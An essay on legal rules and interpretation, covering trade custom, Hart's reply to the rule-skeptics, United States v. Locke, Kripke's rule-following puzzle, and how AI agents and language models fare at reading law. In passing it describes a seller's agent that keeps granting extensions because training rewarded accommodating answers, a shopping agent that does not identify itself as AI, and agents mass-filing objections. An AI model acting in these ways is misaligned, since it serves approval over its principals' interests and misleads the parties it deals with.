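Suppose a developer gives an AI agent that sets a company's prices this instruction: "Act as is customary in the trade and in good faith." Like Article 2, the instruction is openly incomplete and relies on trade custom to supply the rest. It can guide the agent only if a custom exists, the agent can find it, and the custom covers dealings that an AI system conducts.

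An agent with this instruction in Shell's Houston office in January 1974 would have had the contract, the 1970 letter and files that went back no further than 1972. It would probably have refused Nanakuli's request, as the managers did. With the Code as well, it would have known that usage matters but not what suppliers on Oahu did. To learn that, it would have had to call the representative in Hawaii and a rock supplier or two. The developer could have required such calls before the agent enforced a written term against a long-standing customer. Even a complete record of past price holds would not have shown whether the suppliers thought they were obliged to hold prices. The agent would have had to ask them, and to take into account that a supplier might answer differently once money was at stake.

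An agent that learned the custom from reported cases might also learn an outdated version of it. Kraus and Walt discuss a criticism by Charles Goetz and Robert Scott that courts treat their first finding about a usage as a precedent and fail to notice when the trade changes. Conditions in the paving trade on Oahu were changing. By March 1974, state and local governments had begun to let pavers pass on increases in the cost of materials, which removed part of the reason for price protection.

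It can be just as doubtful whether a custom extends to AI agents. The rock suppliers trusted a paver's list of bids because they knew the few pavers on the island. If a paver now used an AI agent to bid on hundreds of jobs a week, the tonnage on its list after a price increase could be enormous. A supplier could say that the custom never covered bidding on that scale. The paver could reply that the custom still serves its purpose of protecting people who bid at fixed prices. An agent's conduct could also change the bargain. If a seller's agent keeps granting extensions because its training rewarded accommodating answers, the buyer may be able to cite them as evidence of a course of performance. The seller could guard against this by having the agent state each time that the extension is a favor.

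Dealings between AI agents, or between agents and online shops, have had little time to produce trade usages. Much of what appeared in 2025 was written rules. That September, Google announced a protocol for payments by AI agents that uses signed records of what the user authorized, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one for purchases made through a chatbot. These protocols are more like the grain association's trade rules than the practice of price protection on Oahu, and publishing a rule does not show that anyone regularly observes it.

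Companies also disagreed about basic points of conduct. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, and complained that the software did not identify itself as an AI agent. Perplexity maintained that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. An agent told only to follow custom could not have settled that question by looking at what others did, so a developer who wanted it to identify itself would have had to write that requirement down.

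## No vehicles in the park, and Hart's reply to the rule-skeptics

The disputes over asphalt and phosphate reached appeal courts because each side had an arguable case. H. L. A. Hart thought the rule-skeptics had paid too much attention to disputes like these, and too little to the many occasions when people apply a rule without trouble. He replied to them in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). According to Leiter, that chapter turned realism into a joke among English-speaking philosophers.

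### Cars, toy cars and a truck on a pedestal

Hart's example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, airplanes and roller skates are harder to classify, because they share some features with cars and lack others. In a lecture published in 1958, Hart called the plain instances of a word its core and the debatable ones its penumbra. The plain instances are familiar and recur in similar contexts, and speakers generally agree about them.

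Careful drafting can shrink the penumbra, but Hart thought it could never remove it. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they have not fully decided what they want. When they banned cars from the park, they decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience. They did not decide whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of toy cars. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice. Maxims of interpretation can help, but they also use general words that need interpreting.

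Hart did not think the choice had to be arbitrary. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 essay in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. Hart also thought it would be a mistake to avoid the choice by declaring in advance that anything with wheels and a motor counts as a vehicle, which would settle the toy car's case before anyone had considered it.

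Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, answered Hart's lecture with a different example. Some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Neighbors who find it ugly object that the rule bans vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule hardly seems meant to keep out monuments. Fuller concluded that readers always rely on a rule's purpose as well as its words. With ordinary cars, the purpose and the words lead to the same result, so nobody notices the reliance on purpose.

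Hart could reply that a pedestal is not a familiar context for a truck, which would put the case in the penumbra. But then we could no longer use the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" to determine where the core ends. Hart conceded much of this in the introduction to his 1983 collected essays. He accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case its words leave open, and that a word can mean something different in a rule from what it means elsewhere.

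### Why doubtful cases need plain ones

Hart's first argument against the skeptics is that doubt about borderline cases presupposes plain ones. Someone who wonders whether a toy car is a vehicle is wondering whether it is enough like the things that certainly are vehicles. If nobody could say that a car is a vehicle, people could learn nothing from the rule and would have no reason to argue about toy cars. So a list of hard cases, however long, cannot show that every case is hard.

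Hart suspected that some skeptics were disappointed absolutists, who expect a rule to settle everything beforehand and conclude that there is no rule when it doesn't. He used promises as an example. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may instead stay with a person who has fallen dangerously ill. Nobody could list every such excuse in advance, but people are still bound to keep their promises.

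This argument shows that plain cases exist, but not what share of the law they make up. It also assumes that agreement about past cars carries over to the next one, which Kripke's puzzle calls into question. Most of the realists could have accepted the argument anyway. Llewellyn, for example, limited his claim about indeterminacy to cases "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable".

### What a judge is asking

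Hart's second argument is against the predictive theory, which holds that a statement of law is a prediction of what courts will do. Holmes told law students in 1897 that by "the law" he meant prophecies of this kind. Llewellyn wrote that rules matter so far as they help people predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings".

Hart objected that this leaves out how people use rules. A driver who accepts the rule about red lights stops at them, criticizes drivers who don't, and cites the rule if a passenger asks why they stopped. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer without it could record that most drivers stop and that the police fine many who don't. They might predict the traffic very well, but would miss that the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. In an earlier chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart likened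 a related mistake to supposing that a game's rules address only its officials and not its players.

The predictive theory works worst for judges. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a contract is binding. If "binding" means that the court will enforce it, she is asking what she is about to do. She could predict her ruling from her old ones, but the prediction would give her no reason to rule that way. The theory also needs a way to distinguish courts from other people who announce decisions, and only rules can supply one. Hart granted that lawyers make predictions, but pointed out that these often resemble the prediction that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally, which is reliable because chess players accept the rule.

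Hart also had an answer to judges such as Hutcheson, who admitted to deciding by intuition. An experienced chess player often moves a piece without thinking about the rules, and a baby might push the same piece to the same square. Only the player is following a rule, because the player would cite it if challenged and object if an opponent broke it. By the same test, a judge who decides by intuition may still be following the law.

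Hart granted that judges could decide by hunch and then pick a suitable rule from a catalogue. He thought most decisions were clearly not made this way, but he offered no evidence. Kent's letter describes something uncomfortably close to deciding by hunch, since he looked for authorities after he had seen what justice required. To find out whether a judge accepts a rule, we would have to see whether she follows it when she dislikes the result. Llewellyn's cases about rejected shipments raised the same question.

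### A scorer who gets it wrong

Hart's third argument is that the skeptics confuse being final with being infallible. He is answering what he considers their most interesting argument, which is that nobody can overrule a supreme court, so its rulings stand whether or not they are correct. To the skeptics, it then seems pointless to say that the rulings could be incorrect, and the law appears to be whatever the court says.

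Suppose two school teams play soccer while a teacher keeps score. A goal counts if the whole ball crosses the line, and nobody can appeal the teacher's record. Blue scores with a shot into the net. A Red shot stops in the mud where rain has washed out the line. The teacher looks at it for a while and gives the goal. Late in the match, another Red shot goes a yard wide while she is checking her phone. She hears cheering and writes down a goal, so Red wins 2–1.

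A Blue player is right to say that the last shot missed, even though the result stands. When the Blue striker shouted "Goal!" earlier, she was applying the scoring rule herself, not guessing what the teacher would write. If the rule were instead that a goal is whatever the teacher decides to call one, they would be playing the game Hart named "scorer's discretion". In that game, the shot that went wide would be a goal like any other, and the players' shouts could only be guesses about what the teacher would decide.

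The shot in the mud shows that an ordinary scorer has some discretion too. She had to choose, and either call would have been defensible, but the rule left her no choice about the shot that went wide. One wrong call on a shot like that doesn't stop the match from being soccer. If she recorded goals as she pleased all season and the teams accepted this, they would be playing the game of scorer's discretion, even if they still called it soccer.

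Hart acknowledged that courts have more power than scorers. A high court's mistake can become a precedent that other courts must follow, whereas a scorer's mistake does not change the rules of the next match. After courts have followed the precedent for fifty years, it is hard to say in what sense it is still a mistake. Hart replied that on any given day judges find a body of rules already in place and regard themselves as bound by it. That seems right, but over a longer period the rules that bind judges include many that earlier judges made, some of them by getting the law wrong.

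### Whose theory did Hart refute?

Leiter thinks Hart refuted a theory that the realists did not hold. Hart wanted to know what the concept of law means and read the realists as answering that question badly, but they were mostly asking why judges decide as they do. Felix Cohen had already made Hart's point about judges when he distinguished a judge's question about a contract from a lawyer's.

Leiter adds that the realists' main argument for indeterminacy came from conflicting methods of interpretation, while Hart's came from the vagueness of words. Fuller's truck, for example, is clearly a vehicle. But under one of Llewellyn's two maxims about statutes, a judge would have to keep to the text and ban the truck, while under the other she could follow the statute's purpose and admit it. Defining "vehicle" more precisely would not remove that conflict.

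Hart partly acknowledged the conflict of methods. He wrote that there is no single way to determine what a precedent stands for, and that later courts may narrow or widen its rule. But he thought that this seldom causes trouble, and that the headnote, the short summary printed above a reported case, "is usually correct enough".

Others read the realists differently from both Hart and Leiter. Michael Steven Green, in *Legal Realism as Theory of Law* (2005), argued that the realists did have a theory of law, which denied that legal rules by themselves give a judge a reason to follow them. If he is right, they do conflict with Hart, though not over predictions. Holtermann, in *Getting Real or Staying Positive* (2016), calls Hart's target a straw man and complains that scholars have usually defended only one national school against his criticism. Leiter, for example, defends the Americans but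 accepts Hart's verdict on Scandinavians such as Ross.

Holtermann describes the American realists' skepticism as "forward-looking". They assumed that the rule about vehicles was valid law, and doubted only that it determined what a court should do in a particular dispute. Their skepticism therefore depends on a view like Hart's, because showing that decisions depart from the legal rules requires first knowing which rules are law. The realists mostly identified those rules as Hart's school would, by looking to statutes and precedents.

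Hart's arguments therefore succeed against anyone who says, as some realists did, that law is only predictions or only what the highest court announces. They do not show that rules explain most decisions. Fuller's truck and the conflicting maxims also suggest a stricter test for the core than Hart's original one, under which a case is plain only when the words, the purpose and any other accepted method all lead to the same result. Holtermann's example of a family driving its SUV through the park to enjoy the scenery would pass this test easily.

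### Is a trampoline landscaping?

A language model might be good at finding the core, because the core depends on agreement among speakers and models learn from an enormous record of what people write. An American judge proposed something like this in an insurance case.

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's backyard. He dug and drained the pit, built retaining walls, and capped them with wood. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued him. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define. The trial judge agreed that installing a trampoline was not landscaping in the everyday sense.

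Writing for a federal appeals court, Judge Branch (2024) affirmed the result in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* without deciding what the word meant. Snell had answered "No" on his policy application when asked whether he built or put up recreational equipment, and Alabama's highest court treats an application as part of the policy. A case can therefore be plain even when the meaning of an important word in it is unclear.

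Judge Kevin Newsom joined the opinion, although he thought Alabama's court had misread the statute about applications. He followed its reading anyway, treating the state court much as the Blue team treated the scorer. He wrote separately about the word "landscaping", which he had spent hours on. One dictionary mentioned only changes to plant cover, which would exclude walkways. Others stressed appearance, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from a house. He had done that himself and considered it landscaping. Photographs of the pit made him feel that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why and distrusted the feeling.

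A law clerk then asked ChatGPT, which answered that installing an in-ground trampoline can be part of landscaping. Google's Bard was less definite. Newsom concluded that models might be useful alongside dictionaries because they learn from everything from novels to comment threads, take context into account, and cost little. He also thought they were fairly transparent, since a judge can publish the question and the answer, whereas judges who choose among dictionary definitions seldom explain their choice.

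Newsom returned to the idea later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase meant. The answers varied in wording but consistently required some tangible force. Following its own precedents, the court upheld the longer sentence even though the robber had only pointed the gun, so the phrase's legal meaning differed from the one the models gave.

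Newsom described the models' answers as predictions of how people use words. In Hart's terms, such predictions are an observer's report on a practice. They may be good evidence of where speakers agree, but a judge still has to decide what the policy or the statute requires.

### Nine ways to ask one question

*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reports are accurate, using 138 invented disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the owner's GPS unit. An earlier study had collected 4,140 judgments from native English speakers, about thirty for each dispute. The researchers gave the disputes to fifteen models and worded the final question in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the customer was covered, with the answers offered as "yes or no" or "no or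 yes", and some asked whether the customer was not covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between lettered options.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under all nine wordings. One 70-billion-parameter version of Llama classified 64 percentage points fewer customers as covered when asked to agree that they were covered than when asked to agree that they were not. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer or judge rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer.

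The table gives their results for five of the models. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in people's answers each model accounted for under the wording that worked best for it.

| Model | Disputes with the same answer in at least 7 of 9 wordings (out of 138) | Best fit with people (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 80 | 0.52 |
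| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 49 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 98 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 medium | 5 | 0.01 |

A model can be fairly consistent and still be almost no use to a judge. Under the simplest wording, Gemma answered that the policy covered the loss in 131 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 did much better than the headline result suggests, because most of its inconsistency came from one or two wordings per dispute. Some of the wordings were also awkward, such as asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. The people had not faced all nine wordings, and some of them would surely have stumbled too.

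GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority of people in 83 percent of disputes, using the best wording and a cutoff fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a legal tool. But the 83 percent figure combines disputes on which nearly everyone agreed with disputes on which people were evenly divided. If sixteen people say yes and fourteen say no, a model that says no has hardly made a mistake. A test of whether a model can identify Hart's core would use only the disputes that people found easy, and check both the model's answers and their consistency.

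The models were also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and none of the fifteen was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before answering. Models have since improved so much that a current one would be unlikely to misread a double negative. Reasoning alone may not make their answers consistent, though. Purushothama and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which commercial models with a reasoning step sometimes gave different answers about who should win a case when asked the same question twice.

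### When the models agree and people don't

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that judges who use models face two gaps, the first of which is reliability. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, the law professors whose work Newsom drew on, had asked a model about a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. The model favored the second filing by more than a hundred to one. Grimmelman and colleagues put the same question to a later model from the same company, and it favored the first by more than two to one. The result reversed again when the sentence the model was completing began with "the date of".

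The second gap is that even a perfectly consistent model might be responding to something other than how people understand the words. GPT-4, for example, was nearly twice as confident about the prenuptial agreement when the researchers named the spouses Jennie and Mark and had Jennie file for divorce. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further and deny that better measurement would make judging objective. In their view, someone still has to decide whose usage counts and what to ask, and applying a legal term is also partly a moral judgment.

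Arbel and Hoffman would answer that courts already rely on dictionaries and judges' intuitions, which nobody tests this way. They do not propose robot judges, and they recommend checking one model against another. In a small contract dispute where neither side can afford experts, a cheap and roughly accurate answer may be better than what they would otherwise get. This defense is reasonable if the court fixes the prompts and models in advance and publishes every answer. Newsom recommends that judges disclose all their questions and the models' answers, which would make prompt shopping easier to spot.

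Newer evidence suggests a problem that comparing models with each other would not reveal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on twenty-five questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often close to people's, but the models' answers clustered tightly while people's were spread out. In some cases, the models' answers also centered on a different value from people's. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 percent of pairings.

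If disagreement among speakers marks the penumbra, then models that all give the same answer to a question that divides people make a doubtful case look plain. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones. They mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books that state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". A librarian or court interpreting that phrase would have had to give reasons, which parents could have challenged. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, and object mainly when this excludes people from a decision they ought to make.

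Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of the gate to Hart's park and gives it only the rule against vehicles. It would probably stop the family's SUV and let pedestrians through. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, it ought to call a warden, because the city has never decided about toy cars. Calling the warden only when three models disagree would be a poor safeguard, because all three might give the same answer to a question that would divide visitors. The city could have the system estimate what percentage of visitors would call the toy car a vehicle, and compare its estimates with a survey. These estimates would not help with the war memorial, because nearly all visitors would agree that a truck is a vehicle.

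## A filing one day late, and how much of the law is uncertain

Hart's toy car is a doubtful case because nobody has decided whether it counts as a vehicle. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court split six to three over a requirement to file before December 31, even though a calendar date seems to leave no room for that kind of doubt.

### The Lockes' gravel claims

Since the nineteenth century, Americans had been able to mine federal land by staking a claim, and many left their claims idle for decades. By 1975 there were an estimated six million or more claims on public land outside the national forests, and officials could not easily tell which were still active. A 1976 act therefore required owners to register their claims with the Bureau of Land Management and then file a paper every year "prior to December 31". Failure to file would "be deemed conclusively to constitute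 an abandonment" of the claim.

The Locke family had bought ten claims near Ely, Nevada, in the 1960s. In 1979–80 they earned more than $1 million from the gravel and other building materials there. They registered the claims on time. When the first yearly filing came due in 1980, their daughter asked the bureau's office in Ely about the deadline and, by her account, was told it was "on or before December 31". The family made the 700-mile round trip to the Reno office and filed the papers on December 31. The bureau accepted them but wrote the following April that the claims were void. The Lockes could not stake the same ground again, as most miners could have, because a 1955 law had ended new claims for common building materials.

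A federal trial judge ruled for the family, reasoning in part that a filing one day late complied "substantially" with the act. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the wording was clear, and noted that even the family's lawyer had conceded that a literal reading required filing by December 30. Marshall reasoned that a deadline would work about as well on almost any date, so its purpose could not show that Congress meant a different date from the one it wrote. He added that if one day late was good enough, ten days late might be too. He also thought people running a large business should have checked the bureau's regulations, which gave the date as December 30.

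Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought Congress had made a drafting mistake. Nobody had offered a reason for ending the filing period one day before the end of the year, and the government admitted that careless drafting might explain it. The same section contained an obvious slip, "on" in place of "or". The bureau's own 1978 pamphlet gave the deadline as "on or before December 31", and the bureau later accepted mailed papers that arrived as late as January 19 if they were postmarked in time. Justice Lewis Powell dissented separately. He thought the phrase was too uncertain for the government to take someone's property over it, and cited courts that had used the same words to mean "by the end of the year".

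### Fairness and the wording

The case is hard to explain if judges decide by what seems fair on the facts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that, if the family's account was true, voiding the claims would seem unfair and inconsistent with the act's purposes, but she still voted with the majority. Her choice was a little easier than it looks because the Court left the trial judge free to consider whether the bureau's bad advice barred the government from enforcing the deadline. She could follow the statute's wording knowing that the family might still keep its livelihood.

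A rule-skeptic can point out that four of the ten federal judges who ruled on the case found respectable legal grounds for the opposite result. In mining law, "abandonment" traditionally required an intent to give up the claim, which the Lockes plainly lacked. Marshall set that meaning aside, relying partly on the words "deemed conclusively" and partly on committee reports and the purpose of the act. He also confined his strictest remarks about literal reading to filing deadlines. Llewellyn might have called filing deadlines a situation type, in which judges see that officials handle many thousands of filings and need firm dates. Since the need for firm dates and the wording of the act favored the same result, the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

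Stevens cited a letter from the bureau's Utah office, which had voided well over 1,400 claims between 1979 and 1983 because their owners filed on December 31. Officials applied the written date to all of them, mostly without any judge. Since so many owners filed on that day, the meaning may have been less plain to miners than it was to Marshall, though some may have understood the deadline and missed it.

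### Some cases or all cases

Nobody went to court over papers filed in November, which were on time under any reading. Frederick Schauer explains in *Legal Realism Untamed* (Texas Law Review, 2013) why such clear cases rarely reach court. When the law is clear, the person who expects to lose usually gives in or settles, and often no dispute arises at all. People who go to trial tend to have an arguable point, and this is even more true of those who appeal. Economists call this the selection effect.

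An example with invented numbers shows how much published decisions could exaggerate the law's uncertainty. Suppose the law is clear in 9,900 of 10,000 situations and doubtful in the other 100. Half of the doubtful situations lead to a published decision, but only one in a thousand of the clear ones do. The law reports then contain 50 doubtful cases and about 10 clear ones, so someone who read only the reports would think the law was doubtful in five out of six situations instead of one in a hundred.

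The realists knew that litigated cases are not typical. Llewellyn limited his claim about legal uncertainty to cases worth litigating, and told his students that such cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". Radin wrote that judges are mostly asked about "marginal cases", which makes the law as a whole look less stable than it is.

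Critical legal studies, a movement of American legal scholars that began in the 1970s, went further. Leiter reports that its members often treated the law as "globally" indeterminate, meaning indeterminate in every case, and claimed the realists as allies. But they argued from general features of language, or from conflicts between moral and political principles that they saw underlying the law, whereas the realists argued from conflicting methods of interpretation.

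One of them, Duncan Kennedy of Harvard, argued in 1973 that if a judge may set a written rule aside in one case, a lawyer can ask for the same in every case, so the rule never settles anything by itself. Schauer answers that this depends on how strongly judges favor the written rule. If they almost never depart from it, the possibility that they might is of little use to a lawyer. That seems right, and it makes the extent of indeterminacy an empirical question about courts.

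The number of uncertain cases is also separate from how uncertain each one is. In *Locke*, a judge could defensibly call the filing late or on time, but no legal argument would have let her give the gravel to a rival company or send the Lockes to prison. As Leiter reads them, the realists claimed only that the law can leave more than one outcome open, which is much weaker than claiming that it allows any decision.

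Scholars sometimes infer that a case has several defensible outcomes because deciding it requires assumptions beyond the text. Leiter quotes a 2009 remark by the law professor Louis Michael Seidman that legal materials frequently, and in his own view always, need help from contestable assumptions and moral judgments. Even if Seidman is right about "always", it doesn't follow that every case has several defensible outcomes. To decide that a November filing is on time, a judge has to assume that Congress meant the ordinary calendar, which is an assumption beyond the text but one that everyone shares.

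### The speed limit that drivers obey

Schauer calls the modest reading of realism "tamed" because it leaves ordinary law almost untouched. He thinks it omits a central realist idea, the gap between paper rules and real rules. He gives the example of a highway with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, where police rarely ticket anyone driving at 74 or less. A driver at 67 has an easy case that will never go to court, but it is easy because of a limit of 74, which appears nowhere in the written law. Schauer calls this "dislocated determinacy," meaning that the outcome is clear because of something other than the official rule.

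If such gaps are common, the realist challenge applies to everyday law as well as appeals. Some of Schauer's examples also involve judges. In trials without a jury, judges routinely ignore many of the formal rules of evidence, and a lawyer who makes a technically correct objection may be scolded. Bernard Wolfman and his collaborators studied Justice William O. Douglas's votes in tax cases and concluded that his working rule was to side with the taxpayer. If five justices voted that way, the government would drop many cases that it ought to win under the written law.

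How common the gaps are is an empirical question, as Schauer insists, and he cites *Locke* as a case in which the paper rule prevailed. He also notes that the real speed limit often depends on the posted one. Where the sign says 55, for example, drivers can usually do 64. Leiter's *Legal Realism and Legal Doctrine* (2015) suggests that the realists succeeded in reforming doctrine in many fields, as with Llewellyn's commercial code, and that this would have closed some of the gaps.

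Hart's distinction between a final decision and a correct one also weakens the speeding example. A driver at 70 is still breaking the law, and an officer may stop the car, so being tolerated is less secure than being permitted. The Lockes learned this when the bureau enforced the written date after they had relied on what an official at the counter had reportedly told them.

### An agent that pays, files and sends

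The realists wrote about human judges, so we can only infer what their argument implies for an AI agent. Such an agent might pay a company's bills, file its forms and send its letters. Nobody has selected these tasks for being legally doubtful. Most of them are probably as plainly lawful as a bookkeeper's, and if the modest reading of realism is right, legal text will be clear enough for nearly all of them.

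The agent also acts before the event, while a judge rules after it. The justices in *Locke* had to decide whether a filing on December 31 was late. An agent working for the family could have filed on December 1 and made the question irrelevant. An agent can avoid much legal doubt with this little effort, though not when every option is doubtful. If a former employee asks the company to delete her records and a tax rule may require keeping them, both deleting and waiting carry some risk.

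A model that learned law mainly from court decisions might overestimate how many of the legal questions it handles are hard. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, warn that litigated cases may not represent disputes in general, because parties do not settle at random. In their data on fair-trial cases from before 2015 at the European Court of Human Rights, the seven-judge chambers found a violation in 87 percent of cases, while the Grand Chamber, which hears the few cases sent up to it, found one in 63 percent. This gap is consistent with a selection effect, although a larger panel might also have judged the same cases differently. Language models also learn from tax guides and office manuals, which should reduce the problem.

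Practice can mislead an agent too. When Schauer wrote, most Americans ignored the tax they owed their states on online purchases from sellers who had not collected it. An agent that followed the statute would have declared those purchases on a household's tax return, while one that imitated what people do would have omitted them. A developer would have had to choose between the paper rule and the real one.

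In other ways the agent's work is harder than an appeal court's. A court knows that a case is doubtful because two lawyers are arguing about it. The agent has no opponent to object and no judge to ask at the moment it acts, so it has to notice doubtful acts itself. Suppose it performs 100,000 acts a week, of which 100 are legally doubtful, and it flags 90 of those but also wrongly flags one in every hundred ordinary acts. It would then flag 1,089 acts a week, only about one in twelve of them doubtful, and would carry out the other ten doubtful acts without noticing the doubt.

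An agent can also make an ordinary act unusual by doing it in bulk. Suppose a town lets any resident object to a building permit on a one-page form, and one resident's agent objects to every pending permit overnight. Each form meets the requirements, but the town wrote its rule when objecting took a person an evening, and it never decided whether anyone may object to everything. An agent that checks each form separately would see only easy cases and miss that open question.

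Finally, copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake. The miners in Utah each read the statute, or failed to read it, on their own, and others in the same position filed in time. If a single agent had handled all their filings and trusted the 1978 pamphlet, it could have filed every paper on December 31. The bureau took three months to tell the Lockes that anything was wrong, so an agent that waited for a complaint before checking its reading would have found the mistake too late to save that year's claims.

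## Kripke's puzzle about addition, and how people and machines extend a rule

The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes even a plain application of a rule correct, such as treating a mining paper filed in November as on time. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he set out an argument that no fact about a person determines which rule that person has been following. He found the argument in the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The argument is the best-known case for meaning skepticism, the doubt that any past use or statement of a rule fixes how it applies to new cases. Some legal scholars concluded from it that law is indeterminate. People who train AI systems on examples face a similar problem in practice.

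### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, since everyone has some limit.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Kripke writes as ⊕:

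x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

| Question | Her answer | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 31 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 125 | 5 |

The skeptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that she remembers her past perfectly. He only asks what made it true that she meant plus. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that such a fact would have to distinguish plus from quus and show why 125 is the answer she ought to give.

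Her past intentions don't seem to settle which rule she meant. She had never thought about 68 + 57, so she never intended to answer 125 to that particular question. She may have intended to go on as before, but that means answering 125 if she was adding and 5 if she was "quadding". She could say that she had a more basic rule in mind, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic can reply that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. If she explains "count" with another rule, he can reinterpret that rule too.

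She could also object that addition is simpler than quaddition. Its simplicity would be a good reason to guess that a stranger was adding, but the skeptic wants to know what would make the guess true.

A more promising candidate is her disposition, or what she would have said if asked. Yesterday she would have answered 125, which excludes quus as defined above. Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that this person is adding badly, but if people's dispositions define what they mean, this person is correctly computing some other function.

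The woman's dispositions also don't cover every number. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so the skeptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break even in another star system, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same kind of object when it arrived, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Kripke's most general objection is that a disposition describes what she would say, not what she should say. The problem of mistakes seems the hardest to solve, because we would already have to know which function she meant in order to set her mistakes aside.

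### Agreement with other people

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that there is no such fact about the woman. On this reading, Wittgenstein asks when other people are entitled to say that she means plus, instead of what makes it true. They are entitled to if her answers "agree with those of the community in enough cases, especially the simple ones". A customer who wants five apples has a practical reason to care whether the grocer passes this test. On this account, it makes no sense to say that a person considered entirely alone is following a rule.

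This answer describes how people use sentences such as "She is adding". It is not the claim that 125 is correct because most people give it. But someone still has to judge whether her answers agree with everyone else's, and that also means following a rule. A skeptic could ask what that person has meant by "agree".

Kripke compared himself to an attorney presenting an argument, which he did not fully endorse. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls that early critics accused Kripke of neglecting the passage right after the paradox, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". On this reading, a woman who has learned to add just writes 125, much as a driver brakes at a red light without first choosing a meaning for "red". The regress from "plus" to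 "count" starts only if we assume that she must interpret the rule before she can apply it.

This account explains how people can follow a rule without an endless supply of further rules. It is less clear how it distinguishes a correct response from a habitual one, though its defenders would say that the practice of adding includes correcting people. Both readings rely on shared training, and critics of the legal use of the puzzle emphasized this.

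### Two signatures on a will

The legal argument is that no fact fixes the meaning of a word, and legal rules consist of words, so no legal rule determines a result even in the easiest case. Arulanantham, in *Breaking the Rules?*, traces versions of it to James Boyle, Mark Tushnet and Charles Yablon, American law professors who wrote in the 1980s. He illustrates it with a rule that two signatures make a will valid. A skeptic could say that the rule has always required a third signature for wills signed electronically, and no decision about paper wills contradicts this.

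Yablon's *Law and Metaphysics*, a 1987 review for lawyers of Kripke's book, distinguishes two ways in which a rule can be indeterminate. A rule has "Kripkean" indeterminacy if nothing about it can ever justify one application over another, and "causal" indeterminacy if competent people cannot arrive at an answer that others would accept as correct. Addition is indeterminate only in the Kripkean sense. An instruction to "dress appropriately" can be clear at one event and causally indeterminate at another. Yablon also notes that a teacher who marks 57 + 68 = 5 wrong is not treating the pupil unfairly.

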